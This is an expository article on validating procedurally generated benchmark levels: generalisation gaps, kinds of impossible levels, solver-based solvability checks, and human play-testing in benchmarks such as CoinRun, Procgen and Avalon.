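# Validating Procedurally Generated Test Levels: Impossible Levels and the Coverage of Held-Out Sets

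## Generators, levels and what a held-out score claims

In procedural generation, a program creates game worlds, mazes, puzzles and similar content that would otherwise be made by hand. Video game studios have long used it to give players a new map each time they start a game. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards, adopted it to test whether an agent can cope with situations it has never met. Their benchmarks use a program, the generator, to produce a practically endless supply of levels instead of relying on a fixed list. The benchmark's designers draw some of these levels for training and others for the test.

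Nobody inspects most generated levels before an agent plays them. A generator may wall off the goal, place it next to the starting point, or almost never produce the kind of enemy the designers had in mind, and none of these faults is visible in the score. Validating generated test levels means finding such faults and working out how much they affect what can be concluded from the score.

### From a seed to a level

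A generator is a function, which *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) writes as $\mathcal{E} = g_\theta(z)$. The input $z$, drawn from a distribution $p(z)$, determines the layout, entities, objectives and constraints, and the output is an environment in which an agent can act. In most benchmarks, $z$ consists of parameters and a seed. The parameters, such as map size or number of enemies, set the broad character of the level. The seed is an integer that starts the stream of pseudorandom numbers the program uses to make all its remaining choices. A given seed always starts the same stream, so anyone with the program, parameters and seed can reproduce the level.

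*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical generator for a small dungeon game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to grab a key and leave through a door while enemies roam the map. The program carves a maze with Prim's algorithm, a standard method for linking all the cells of a grid without loops, and then removes some of the walls at random. It puts the player on a random empty tile, then the key and the door at random places far from the player, and finally the enemies, also at a distance. A difficulty parameter between 0 and 1 controls how many dangerous objects there are and how hard the layout is to navigate. By the paper's estimate, each of the four games studied has around $10^8$ possible levels at low difficulty and $10^{24}$ at high difficulty.

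A generator's factors are the properties it varies. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes black-box generators, which accept only a seed, from generators that let the researcher set the factors directly. To get a level with three enemies from a seed-only generator, a researcher has to generate many levels and label them afterwards, or work inside the generator's code.

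*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark that gives the researcher direct control over its levels. It is a 3D survival game in which the agent must find and eat food while avoiding predators and falls. Its 20 tasks share the same physics, actions and reward, and differ only in the worlds that their generators make. The climbing task's generator, for instance, puts food only where the agent has to climb to get it. The worlds have many factors, including 34 settings for the base terrain and 43 for the vegetation zones and their colours, but each task's generator sets them all from a single difficulty number between 0 and 1. In the jumping task, a higher number widens the chasm and narrows the stretch where a jump can succeed. Two levels with identical factors still differ in where the objects lie and in the exact shape of the island.

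### Why a few fixed levels will not do

An agent that trains on a handful of fixed levels can learn to play those levels without learning to play the game in general. Justesen and colleagues trained an agent on a single hand-made level of their Zelda game, where it scored 6.97 out of a possible 8. On the other four hand-made levels it scored between −0.58 and 0.07, and on three of these an agent pressing buttons at random did better. Training on four levels instead of one helped only a little. The agent scored about 7 to 8 on each of the four, but 1.91 on the fifth.

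A fixed sequence of levels can hide poor generalization for a long time. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on 16 generated games in which agents trained on levels in a fixed order, moving to the next level each time they completed one. In most of the games, the agents became competent over the first several levels. When the researchers then shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that carried over to other levels from the same generator.

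### The CoinRun and Procgen protocols

The usual remedy goes back to CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built for the purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right while avoiding deadly obstacles. An episode ends when the character reaches the coin, dies or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. Each level is generated deterministically from one of $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) seeds. The experimenters trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and trained one more agent on a new level every episode. They measured how often each agent completed levels from its own training set and levels it had never seen. Training and test levels came from the same distribution, so apart from chance, any difference between the two scores had to come from overfitting.

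That difference is the generalisation gap. In the notation of Kirk and colleagues, with $R$ for a policy's expected score and a policy $\pi$ being the agent's rule for choosing actions,

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training levels}) - R(\pi, \text{test levels}).$$

For the better of the two standard network architectures that Cobbe and colleagues tried on CoinRun, the results in per cent of levels completed were these (the gaps follow by subtraction):

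| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| unlimited | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

Judging by scores on training levels alone, all five agents appear to play about equally well. The small negative gap in the last row is within the variation between repeated runs.

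Kirk and colleagues point out that a gap near zero is weak evidence on its own. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it fails equally on both sets, and if the test levels are easier than the training levels, the gap shrinks without any gain in ability. They recommend using the gap to supplement the test score, never to replace it.

OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) extended the method from CoinRun to 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels of each game in the standard, hard setting and 200 in the easy setting, which needs less compute. Both settings test on the full distribution of levels, which in practice means a new seed for each episode. They chose 500 because generalisation begins to appear at about that size (OpenAI gives a range of 500 to 1,000 levels), although in some games the gap between training and test performance closes only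 at around 10,000.

Researchers still work this way. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,000 CoinRun agents, each trained on 20 levels and tested on 500 others. It also reports a similar experiment on MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds, with one training level per agent and 1,000 test levels.

Many newer benchmarks replace the open-ended test with a held-out set, a fixed collection of levels that everybody uses. Avalon has 50 such levels for each of its tasks, 1,000 in all. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) describes a suite of 37 grid-world tasks for both trained agents and language models, with 25 fixed evaluation seeds for each combination of task and difficulty. These seeds are derived from a cryptographic hash of the task's name and difficulty, so every submission runs on the same 3,700 episodes. A separate pool of 2,000 seeds per combination is used for training.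 A fixed set makes comparisons between agents much fairer, since no agent gets an easier draw. But a bad level in the set affects every score until somebody removes it, whereas in an open-ended test it would be gone by the next episode.

### The quantity behind the score

Write $c$ for everything that determines a level, seed and parameters together, and $s(\pi, c)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ completes level $c$. Let $p$ be the target distribution, the distribution of levels about which the benchmark's designers want to make a statement. What they would like to know is

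$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\,[\,s(\pi, c)\,],$$

the expected success of the policy on a level drawn from $p$. (Kirk and colleagues give the same definition with total reward in place of success.) Nobody can play $10^{24}$ levels, so the designers take $n$ of them, $c_1, \dots, c_n$, let the agent play each one, and report the mean

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the agent completes level $c_i$ and 0 if it fails. When the levels are independent draws from $p$, the expected value of $\hat{J}$ is exactly $J$, and $n$ affects only how far a particular result is likely to stray from it.

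Readers of a benchmark usually take $\hat{J}$ as a measure of how well the agent has mastered jumping, planning or navigation across everything the generator can produce, rather than just how often a program reached some coins. That reading holds only if failures reflect a lack of skill, successes reflect skill, and the $n$ levels are representative of $p$.

A failure is evidence about the agent only if the level can be completed. On an impossible level $s(\pi, c) = 0$ for every policy, so the level adds a zero to every agent's mean. A success is informative only if completing the level takes the skill the designers meant to test. Kirk and colleagues observe that researchers normally assume every generated level is solvable. As a counterexample, they describe mazes made by scattering blocks at random on a grid, some of which have no path while many others are trivially easy. Albrecht and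 colleagues claim only that an agent in Avalon "usually" has to perform the intended task to reach the food.

A set of levels can fail to represent $p$ even if every level in it is flawless, because representing $p$ is a property of the whole set. Independently drawn levels represent $p$ on average, but any single sample of 25 or 50 may miss a rare factor value or contain too many levels with a common one. For a seed-only generator, Kirk and colleagues consider the full distribution the only meaningful test set, and a random sample of seeds approximates it.

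How much a violation matters also depends on how the designers combine the results. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), a study of small programs that control game characters, runs each candidate on $N$ seeds and keeps its lowest score instead of the mean. It does this so that a lucky starting position can't raise a poor candidate's score, and so that the search can drop a candidate as soon as one seed scores below the best minimum so far. Under this rule, a single unwinnable level would give every candidate the same low score, so the study's generators are designed to exclude such levels, including ones where the character starts trapped in a corner.

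### A difficulty setting leaves the distribution open

The formula for $J$ takes $p$ as given, and for a generator with a difficulty setting it is not given. Such a generator defines a separate distribution of levels for each difficulty $d$. A single distribution exists only after somebody has decided how often each difficulty comes up, that is, has chosen weights $w(d)$ that sum to one:

$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_d w(d)\, J_d(\pi).$$

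CoinRun's generator picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and then builds the level to match. Procgen's "easy" and "hard" are names for two different distributions, and Cobbe and colleagues note that individual levels vary widely in difficulty within each. In Agentick, a difficulty label selects a range of generator parameters. Berseth computes a score for each task at each of four difficulties and then averages them, which amounts to $w(d) = 1/4$. Equal weighting is a reasonable convention, but nothing about the tasks requires it.

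The choice of difficulty distribution can change a score a good deal. In the crossing game Frogs, Justesen and colleagues tested the same agents on 30 levels at difficulty 0.5 and 30 at difficulty 1. The agents won 81% of episodes on the easier set and 57% on the harder one. Weighting the two sets equally would give a score of 69%. All three figures are correct, but readers can't interpret any of them without knowing how the difficulty was chosen.

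The same agents won no episodes on the five human-designed Frogs levels. A held-out score from a generator measures performance only on levels from that generator. If the designers were targeting human-made levels, no number of generated test levels would have revealed the failure.

Avalon's baseline agents and the most successful of the Frogs agents trained adaptively, on levels that got harder when they won and easier when they lost. The training distribution then depends on the agent, so "tested on the same distribution as in training" has no definite meaning. The designers have to fix the test distribution separately and state what it is.

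### Four senses of "impossible"

People who call a level impossible may mean quite different things. Take a corridor in the shape of an arch, where `#` is wall, dots are open floor, the player starts at `S` and has to reach `G`, and each step moves the player by one cell:

```
#########
#...S...#
#.#####.#
#.#####.#
#G#####.#
#########
```

The shortest solution takes six steps, three to the left and three down.

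If the generator had put one more block in the left leg, there would be no path to the goal. Placing blocks at random regularly produces this fault. Kruskal's algorithm avoids it by connecting every open cell to every other, so a path always exists. This algorithm generates the mazes in Procgen and in RandomMazes, an environment that Cobbe and colleagues tested alongside CoinRun.

If the leg is open but the time limit is five steps, the level is still impossible, but the map is sound and a longer limit would make the level solvable. Whether a limit is long enough has to be measured. An optimal CoinRun agent needs between 50 and 500 steps, well under the limit of 1,000. For training in Avalon, Albrecht and colleagues tuned the limits so that 98% of human trials fit within them. The other 2% took longer than an agent would have been allowed.

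A third case arises when the agent cannot see enough. Suppose the limit is ten steps, the agent sees only the eight cells around it, and the generator produces the mirror image of the maze, with the goal at the foot of the right leg, just as often. The two mazes look identical from the starting cell. The agent needs five steps to get its first view of the end of a leg. If it has picked the wrong leg, it needs five more to walk back and six to reach the goal, sixteen in all. An agent that tries the left leg with probability $q$ therefore completes the first maze with probability at most $q$ and the second with probability at most $1-q$. Its average over the two is at most one half, so no policy completes both reliably, even though each maze has a six-step solution.

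*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) treats this situation in terms of regret, the shortfall of a policy on a level against the best policy for that level. When two levels share no optimal policy and the agent cannot tell which one it is in, some regret remains whatever it does, and the paper calls this regret irreducible. Irreducible regret can harm training as well as testing. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) finds that methods which train against the worst-case regret may produce policies that do badly on many other levels when such levels are included. Whether regret is irreducible depends on what the agent can observe and remember. Several Procgen games have a variant with larger worlds and, in some cases, a view limited to a small patch, and only agents that remember what they have seen can complete those levels reliably.

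The fourth sense is the weakest. Suppose the whole map is visible and time is ample, but a guard patrols the left leg and leaves a gap that opens for one step at a time. A solution exists, but if none of the available agents finds it and the human testers give up too, the record contains only failures, just as it would if the leg were blocked. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately set up something close to this. For each of eight Procgen games, they picked a single level on which random play almost never earns a reward, and they present these levels as hard exploration problems rather than broken ones. After 200 million steps of training on that one level, their standard agent had an average return of zero in all eight games.

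The word "impossible" is best reserved for the first two cases, in which no sequence of permitted actions completes the level within the time limit. The maze with the hidden goal is possible in this sense, even if it is a poor test of an agent that cannot see the goal. Its witness, a recorded solution that anyone can replay, is "three left, three down". A level that every player so far has failed is unsolved, and may be either impossible or merely hard.

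Cobbe and colleagues write that the Procgen generators are meant to make every level solvable but that this is "not strictly guaranteed", and that they believe more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable. The generators include some precautions. For example, the one for the platform game Jumper roughens long vertical walls so that the player can find a foothold, and the one for Climber leaves out an enemy whose position would make the level unsolvable. The 99% figure comes with no count of tested levels or method of testing, and they do not specify whether "solvable" takes the time limit into account.

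The CoinRun results of 2018 offer some indirect support. An agent completed 98.29% of unseen levels, so roughly that share was solvable in that earlier version of the game. The result doesn't show whether the remaining 1.71% were solvable, because a failed attempt looks the same whether the level was impossible or the agent wasn't good enough. Albrecht and colleagues investigated the levels that people had reported as practically impossible and found that one of Avalon's original 1,000 really was.

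## Proving by computation that a level can be solved

A program that has a level's map and the game's rules can often determine whether the level has a solution before any agent plays it. How useful the answer is depends on how many of the rules the program takes into account and on what the designers mean by solvability. *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk, 2024) surveyed 86 level generators, and its solvability category covers both a yes-or-no answer and the share of a level that a player can get through. A test level needs the yes-or-no answer, because an agent can get through 90% of a level that is impossible to finish, such as one missing its last bridge.

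### Checking for a path

The fastest check is a flood fill. The program marks the player's starting cell, then repeatedly marks every open cell next to a marked one until there are none left to mark. If the goal is marked, a path exists. The program handles each cell once, so even a large map takes very little time.

*ProcTHOR* (2022), which generates furnished houses for simulated household robots, uses a check of this kind. Its validator places the robot in the house and searches outward over a grid of points 0.25 metres apart. Every room must contain at least five points that the robot can reach without moving any object. If a room fails, the generator makes another house from the same room specification, to keep the mix of specifications unchanged. Because the check does not allow the robot to move objects, it may reject a house that a robot could cross by pushing a chair aside.

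In a plain maze a flood fill settles everything except the time limit. It stops being enough once the player can change the map, as with a key and a locked door. In these two corridors the player starts at `S`, picks up the key `K` by stepping on it, and needs the key to pass the door `D` and reach `G`:

```
Level A        Level B
#########      #########
#K.S.D.G#      #..S.DKG#
#########      #########
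```

A flood fill has to treat the door as either floor or wall. If the door counts as floor, the fill marks all seven cells in both levels and accepts both, and if it counts as wall, the fill rejects both. But level A has a solution, while level B has none because the key is behind the door it opens.

### Searching the states of the game

To tell the two levels apart, the program has to search over states instead of cells. A state contains everything that affects what can happen next, here the player's position and whether the player holds the key. The cells are numbered 1 to 7 from the left. In level B the search starts at (3, no key). One move leads to (2, no key) or (4, no key), and another move left from cell 2 leads to (1, no key). The door blocks the way past cell 4. The search has now tried every move from all four states it can reach, and none of them is the goal, so level B is impossible.

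In level A, the same procedure reaches (1, key) by moving left twice. It can then pass the door and reach the goal by moving right six times. Breadth-first search visits states in order of their distance from the start, so it also proves that no solution is shorter than eight moves, which determines whether the level can be solved within its time limit.

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the method for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. A state is a pair $(p, B)$, where $p$ is the player's cell and $B$ is the set of cells that hold boxes. From each state the solver tries four moves, and a move into a box is allowed only if the cell beyond the box is free. The search succeeds when $B$ equals the set of marked squares. Before the search, a quick filter removes unsolvable layouts, such as those with a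 box in a corner, where the player cannot push it out.

The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of boxes. A 10-by-10 Sokoban level with a wall around it has at most 64 open cells. Four boxes can occupy them in $\binom{64}{4} = 635{,}376$ ways, and the player can stand in any of the 60 remaining cells, which makes about 38 million states. A computer can handle that many, but ten boxes give about $8 \times 10^{12}$. Clever programming can't remove the problem altogether, because Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, as *AI planning in the imagination* (2023) notes, and no known method for such problems stays fast as the levels grow.

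A\* search reduces the work by looking at promising states first. It ranks each state by $g + h$, where $g$ is the number of moves made so far and $h$ is an estimate of how many remain. If $h$ never overestimates, the first solution A\* finds is a shortest one. A\* saves work mostly on levels that have a solution. On an impossible level, it must search every reachable state, as breadth-first search does, except those its estimate can rule out as dead ends.

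### Handing the level to a constraint solver

The alternative is to write the level and the rules as a set of logical conditions and give them to a general-purpose solver. For a maze with start $S$, goal $G$ and a limit of $T$ moves, let $x_{c,t}$ be true if the player is in cell $c$ after $t$ moves. The conditions are

$$x_{S,0}, \qquad x_{c,t+1} \Rightarrow \bigvee_{c' \in N(c)} x_{c',t}, \qquad \bigvee_{t \le T} x_{G,t},$$

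where $N(c)$ contains $c$ and its open neighbours, and the player is in exactly one cell at a time. They state that the player begins at $S$, moves at most one cell per step, and is at $G$ at some point within the limit. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying such formulas, either returns values from which one can read off the route, or proves that there are none. If $T$ is the benchmark's own time limit, that proof establishes exactly what "impossible" means here. If $T$ is smaller, it only rules out short solutions.

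Defining a cell as reachable if one of its neighbours is, without a time index, fails in SAT. *On Grid Graph Reachability and Puzzle Games* (2023) explains that a solver can satisfy these conditions by marking every cell as reachable. Two cells in a sealed room then each count as reachable because the other does. Putting the cells of the path in an order prevents this circular reasoning. Answer-set programming, a related kind of logic, excludes it by definition, because it accepts only conclusions that it can derive from the starting facts. *SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2014) gives answer-set programming's compact treatment of reachability as one reason why answer-set solvers are more common than SAT solvers in level generation.

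Recent benchmarks also use two other families of solver. SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories") add arithmetic and other kinds of data to the true-or-false variables. Integer programming solvers work with whole numbers and linear inequalities, which suit schedules and budgets better than mazes. Unlike an exhaustive search of the states, all these solvers can rule out large groups of states by deduction and fill in parts of a level that the designer has left open, but their answers are no more certain.

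### Solved, impossible or undecided

A search or solver can end in three ways. It may find a solution, which is a witness that the level can be solved. It may exhaust all possibilities without finding one, which proves the level impossible under the rules as programmed. Or it may run out of time, memory or permitted states, which leaves the level undecided.

Counting undecided levels as impossible can cause large errors, as results from Sokoban show. *Level Generation Through Large Language Models* (2023) ran an A\* agent on two collections. The agent solved all 438,000 levels taken from Boxoban, a set of generated levels with four boxes each, but only 282 of the roughly 500 levels in Microban, which one person designed. A puzzle designer is very unlikely to have published more than 200 impossible puzzles. XSokoban, a collection of 90 levels, is even harder. According to *Solving Sokoban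 with forward-backward reinforcement learning* (2021), solving the whole set remained an open problem for more than 20 years, until an algorithm called FESS did it in 2020. Counting the unsolved levels as impossible in 2015 would therefore have misclassified all of them.

When a solver leaves some levels undecided, the solvable share of a generator's levels should be reported as a range. If the solver finds solutions for a share $s$ of the levels and proves a share $u$ impossible, the solvable share lies between $s$ and $1-u$. *Improving Solvability for Procedurally Generated Challenges in Physical Solitaire Games* (Goadrich and Droscha, 2018) cites such a range for Thoughtful Solitaire, a version of the card game Klondike in which the player knows where every card is. Between 82% and 91.44% of its deals are solvable, which leaves 9.44% undecided.

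The solver in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* expands a limited number of states, and the generator replaces any level the solver can't finish within that limit. Every level it keeps is therefore solvable. The rejected levels include both impossible levels and solvable ones that were too hard for the solver, and discarding the solvable ones biases the test towards easy levels.

A solution also has to fit within the time limit. The A\* agent's Boxoban solutions ranged from 6 to 206 moves, and *AI planning in the imagination* uses Boxoban levels in episodes that end after 50 timesteps. The two studies may have used different parts of the collection, but a level whose shortest solution takes more than 50 moves would be impossible in those episodes, even if a solver had found a solution.

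### Building levels that come with a solution

Checking afterwards is wasteful if most levels fail. Beukman, Cleghorn and James (2022), in *Procedural Content Generation using Neuroevolution and Novelty Search*, measured how often levels made of random tiles are solvable. For mazes where the player must get from the top left corner to the bottom right, the rate was 0.2%, or one maze out of the 500 generated. If each cell is equally likely to be wall or floor, both corners are open only a quarter of the time, and there must also be a path between them. For a simplified *Super Mario Bros.*, the rate was 8%. The maze figure is exact because a search can exhaust a small grid. The Mario figure counts only levels that an A\* agent completed in at least one of five attempts, so the true rate may be higher.

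A generator can avoid the waste by working backwards from a solved level. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a Sokoban generator that does this. It first carves the floor out of solid wall with a random walk that changes direction with probability 0.35 at each step. It then places the targets and the player, puts a box on each target, and plays in reverse, with the player pulling the boxes away. Each pull is a push when read backwards, so the reversed sequence of moves is a witness that the level can be solved. The process stops when it runs out of new positions or reaches a maximum number of configurations. The method needs rules that can run backwards, which is easy for boxes and much harder for enemies that move at random.

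The random walk in the first step is an example of building the path before the level. The walk has visited every floor cell, so a player can in principle reach any of them. The same idea works for the key-and-door corridor. The generator chooses a route from the start to the key, then the door, then the goal, and puts walls only where the route does not go. The guarantee holds only if no later step, such as adding furniture or monsters, affects the route.

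A constraint solver can also treat solvability as one of the conditions it must satisfy while filling in the map. Sturgeon, a generator for tile-based levels, does this in two ways, described in *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2025). For games in which the player only has to reach a goal, it requires a path from start to goal, using a template of how the player can move. Further path conditions can ensure that the player can reach keys and doors. For games with more complicated rules, it generates the level together with a complete playthrough, a sequence of states in which each follows from the previous one by the rules and the last is a win. Bazzaz and Cooper used Sturgeon to make a corpus of levels for four games. They ran several solvers in parallel on each level, took the answer of whichever finished first, and stored a solution with every solvable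 level. They also deliberately made impossible levels, in most of the games by requiring that no path to the goal exist, and these can be used to test solvability checkers.

Changing a single tile can change whether a level is solvable. Bazzaz and Cooper took 100 levels from each game in their corpus, replaced single tiles at random, and recorded how often the change made a solvable level unsolvable or the reverse. This happened with about 17% of changes in the two platform games, 43% in the cave mazes, and 79% in the Sokoban-like game. Designers therefore have to recheck a level after any edit, even a cosmetic one.

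### What the guarantee does to variety

Some methods raise the share of solvable levels without guaranteeing that every level can be solved. Goadrich and Droscha studied BoxOff, a puzzle in which the player clears a board of coloured tokens in pairs. The player can remove two tokens of the same colour if the rectangle they span contains no other token. On a board of 24 squares with four colours, shuffling the tokens gave a solvable layout 27% of the time. They then replaced the tokens with L-shaped tiles, each of which has two squares of one colour and one of another, so that every board contains some easy first moves. This raised the solvable share to 88%, and on a board of 36 squares with six colours it raised the share from 3% to 57%. They measured each rate by running a breadth-first solver on 1,000 layouts.

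The tiles can produce far fewer boards than shuffled tokens can. For the smaller board, Goadrich and Droscha put the number of layouts at about $10^{11}$ with shuffled tokens and $10^6$ with tiles. Both look too low, since 24 tokens in four colours can be arranged in $24!/(6!)^4 \approx 2 \times 10^{12}$ ways, and eight tiles with two orientations each in $2^8 \times 8! \approx 10^7$. The tiles therefore keep about one layout in 100,000 by the published counts, or one in 200,000 by the higher ones. Most of the lost layouts were unsolvable, but hundreds of billions were solvable. The boards also became easier, and random moves now cleared about 26% of them. These losses are acceptable in a physical game, because the player has no solver at hand. A benchmark designer with a solver could instead keep shuffling tokens and discard the unsolvable boards, which would take about four attempts per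 solvable board. If only 0.2% were solvable, as with the random mazes, it would take 500 attempts, which is still practical when a check takes milliseconds.

Beukman and colleagues used evolution to train a neural network that generates levels, and rewarded it for levels that were solvable and unlike those of other networks. All of its mazes were solvable, as were 98% of its Mario levels. They then compared the routes that an A\* agent took through different levels from the same generator. On this measure of variety, the network's mazes scored 0.13 on average, and those of the four competing methods scored between 0.40 and 0.43. On a second measure, based on how well two levels compress together, the network's mazes scored 0.488 and the others 0.493 to 0.525. So the network's mazes varied about as much in their tiles as those of the other methods, but similar routes solved many of them. The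 route score varied widely between the five training runs (standard deviation 0.17), so some of the networks must have done better than the average suggests.

A less obvious problem with solver-based generation is that the solver returns the first level it finds, and nothing in the conditions determines how often each possible level appears. Bazzaz and Cooper shuffle the order of the variables to get different levels. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee unique levels, though they found no serious duplication in a preliminary look. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) uses Sturgeon to produce levels across a range of measured properties, and counts an attempt as a success if it produces a level within a fixed time. Here too, if a combination of properties yields no level within the limit, it may be impossible or may just need more time.

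### Solver checks in benchmarks for language models

Designers of tests for language models also use these tools. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can solve planning problems directly, such as assigning crews to jobs or deciding which warehouses to open. A language model writes each problem from a randomly drawn outline (say, a mid-size electronics retailer in peak season), and Gurobi, a commercial solver for integer programming, checks whether all the constraints can hold at once. If they can't, Gurobi returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which the language model can use to revise the problem, for up to nine rounds. Tso and colleagues then discard every problem for which Gurobi can't prove a solution optimal within the time limit. This is stricter than requiring solvability, because a solver can find a valid plan without proving that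 no better one exists. They kept 200 problems, 20 in each of ten domains, and don't report how many they discarded.

The check is useful when scores are low. On crew assignment, six leading models produced one valid plan in 120 combined attempts. Without the solver, a reader would suspect that the problems were impossible. Gurobi had solved all 20, so contradictory constraints can't explain the low scores, at least in the version of the problems that Gurobi received.

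Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) publish their counts in *MANTRA*. Their benchmark tests whether agents follow written procedures, such as a company's rules for buying hardware, when they call software tools. A language model writes a scenario and a list of checks that a correct sequence of tool calls must pass. Separately, it writes a formal model of the procedure, which defines the permitted sequences. The SMT solver Z3 then searches sequences of up to 16 calls for disagreements between the checks and the model. The forward search looks for a sequence that passes the checks but breaks the model's conditions for using a tool, and the backward search looks for one that the model allows but that fails exactly one check. A language model proposes repairs for the conflicts, for at most five rounds.

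| Stage | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Generated | 703 |
| Passed the forward search | 373 |
| Passed the backward search | 297 |
| Kept after inspection by hand | 285 |

The automatic procedure failed to validate 406 tasks, or 58%. Anand and colleagues did not review these, but note that more rounds or human review would recover some of them. The unvalidated tasks belong with the undecided levels. The 12 tasks removed by hand had faults such as checks that required an exact string of text.

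Z3 shows here that two texts by the same language model agree, which is weaker than a proof that the task has a solution. Neither search, as Anand and colleagues describe it, tests whether any sequence passes all the checks together. If the checks contradicted each other, no sequence would pass them, so the forward search would find no conflict. The backward search would catch many such cases but miss others, such as a formal model that permits no sequence at all. One more query, for a sequence that satisfies both the formal model and every check, would test for a solution directly and return one if it exists. Anand and colleagues inspected all the tasks that passed and found none in which the language model had made the same mistake in both texts.

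### When the solver's rules are not the game's

Every verdict so far holds only for the solver's rules, which may differ from those in the game engine, the program that runs the level. If the solver's rules are too permissive, for instance about how far the player can jump, it accepts impossible levels, and if they are too strict, it rejects levels that players could complete.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a strict solver in *Ensemble Learning For Mega Man Level Generation*. They generated 50 levels in the style of the platform game *Mega Man* and checked them twice. A coarse check, which required only an unbroken chain of rooms from start to finish, passed 98%. An A\* agent that moved tile by tile, with jumps estimated from recorded routes through the original levels, completed 32%. The agent could not use movable objects, and it stopped at traps that take some of the player's health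 even when another route existed. Li and colleagues therefore call the 32% a lower bound. The chain of rooms gives an upper bound, so we know only that between 32% and 98% of the levels were playable.

The designer can catch a solver that is too generous by replaying its witness in the real engine. The designer resets the engine with the level's parameters and seed, feeds it the recorded actions one at a time, and checks that it reports a win before the time limit. Suppose the engine in the corridor example requires one extra action to pick up the key and another to open the door. The eight-move witness for level A then fails at the door, and comparing the solver's states with the engine's shows where the two first differ. The real solution takes ten actions, so with a limit of eight the level is impossible in the engine, although the solver has solved it. The designer can also store the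 witnesses and rerun them all whenever the engine changes.

Beukman and colleagues trained their Mario generators with a fast, simplified simulation and reported final solvability from the full one. They ran the agent five times per level because its performance varied between runs. In a game with randomness, a witness may need to include the random seed as well as the actions, and even then it shows only that the level can be won with that seed.

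A scripted player avoids the second set of rules. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) presents a platform on which agents learn to follow instructions in a synthetic subset of English, and it includes a hand-written bot meant to stand in for a human teacher. When such a bot completes a task, the actions it took in the engine prove that the task can be solved. If the bot fails, the task may still be solvable.

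With language models, the "engine" is the written prompt and the program that marks the answer. The marking program in ConstraintBench checks every constraint and recalculates the cost from the language model's decisions rather than using the total the model reports. But it uses the same mathematical formulation as the Gurobi model, so any mistake in translating the prompt would appear in both. In project planning, all six language models made tasks too short in nearly every problem, which Tso and colleagues attribute to the models misreading how durations work. A prompt that left it unclear whether a task's final period counts towards its duration would produce the same pattern, and running Gurobi's solution through the marking program would not show which explanation was right. To find out, somebody would have to work out a plan from the prompt alone.

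Replay can't correct a solver that is too strict, because a level it has wrongly rejected has no solution to replay. The problem is worst in three-dimensional worlds like Avalon's, where the exact shape of the terrain determines whether the player can climb a slope, and any solver simple enough to search exhaustively has to leave out much of that detail. The mistake can be found only if somebody completes the level in the game itself.

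## Finding impossible levels by having people and agents play them

The searches described so far won't work on a level in Avalon. At every step the agent sets 21 values: 18 for moving and turning its head, body and hands, two for gripping and one for jumping. Even if a search program allowed only three settings for each of the 18 and two for each of the others, it would have $3^{18} \times 2^3$, or about 3.1 billion, actions to try from the starting position alone. The simulator runs about 7,000 steps a second, according to Albrecht and colleagues, so trying each action once would take about five days. The program also couldn't save work by merging routes, as it does in a maze when they reach the same cell, because Avalon's positions are continuous and two routes almost never end in exactly the same state.

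Designers of such benchmarks have to look for impossible levels by playing them. A single success shows that a level is possible. Avalon is deterministic, so the same actions from the same seed always have the same result, and Albrecht and colleagues published the recorded movements of all their players. Each successful recording could therefore prove that its level is possible. However, the agent's actions correspond only roughly to the virtual-reality controls the players used, so a strict check would replay the recording through the agent's interface.

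Failures are much harder to interpret, and most of the work in a play test goes into them.

### Avalon's play test

Albrecht and colleagues recruited 32 volunteers (an appendix says thirty), whose experience with similar games ranged from none to a lot. Each volunteer gave ten hours within a week. They spent the first three setting up a headset and playing at least two practice levels of each of the 20 tasks, and the other seven playing levels picked at random from the 1,000 in the held-out set. They received a headset or $30 an hour, and the three best performers won prizes of up to $200, so the players had some reason to keep trying. Compensation totaled about $12,000, or $12 per level.

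The players had 15 minutes per level in the two longest tasks, 10 minutes in five others and 5 minutes in the remaining 13. Agents get the same limits in testing, so a player who finishes in time also shows that the limit is long enough.

The test produced 6,145 recorded episodes and about 215 hours of play, and at least five different players attempted each level. In 962 episodes, or 16%, the player died or ran out of time without eating anything. Albrecht and colleagues count the other 5,183 as successes.

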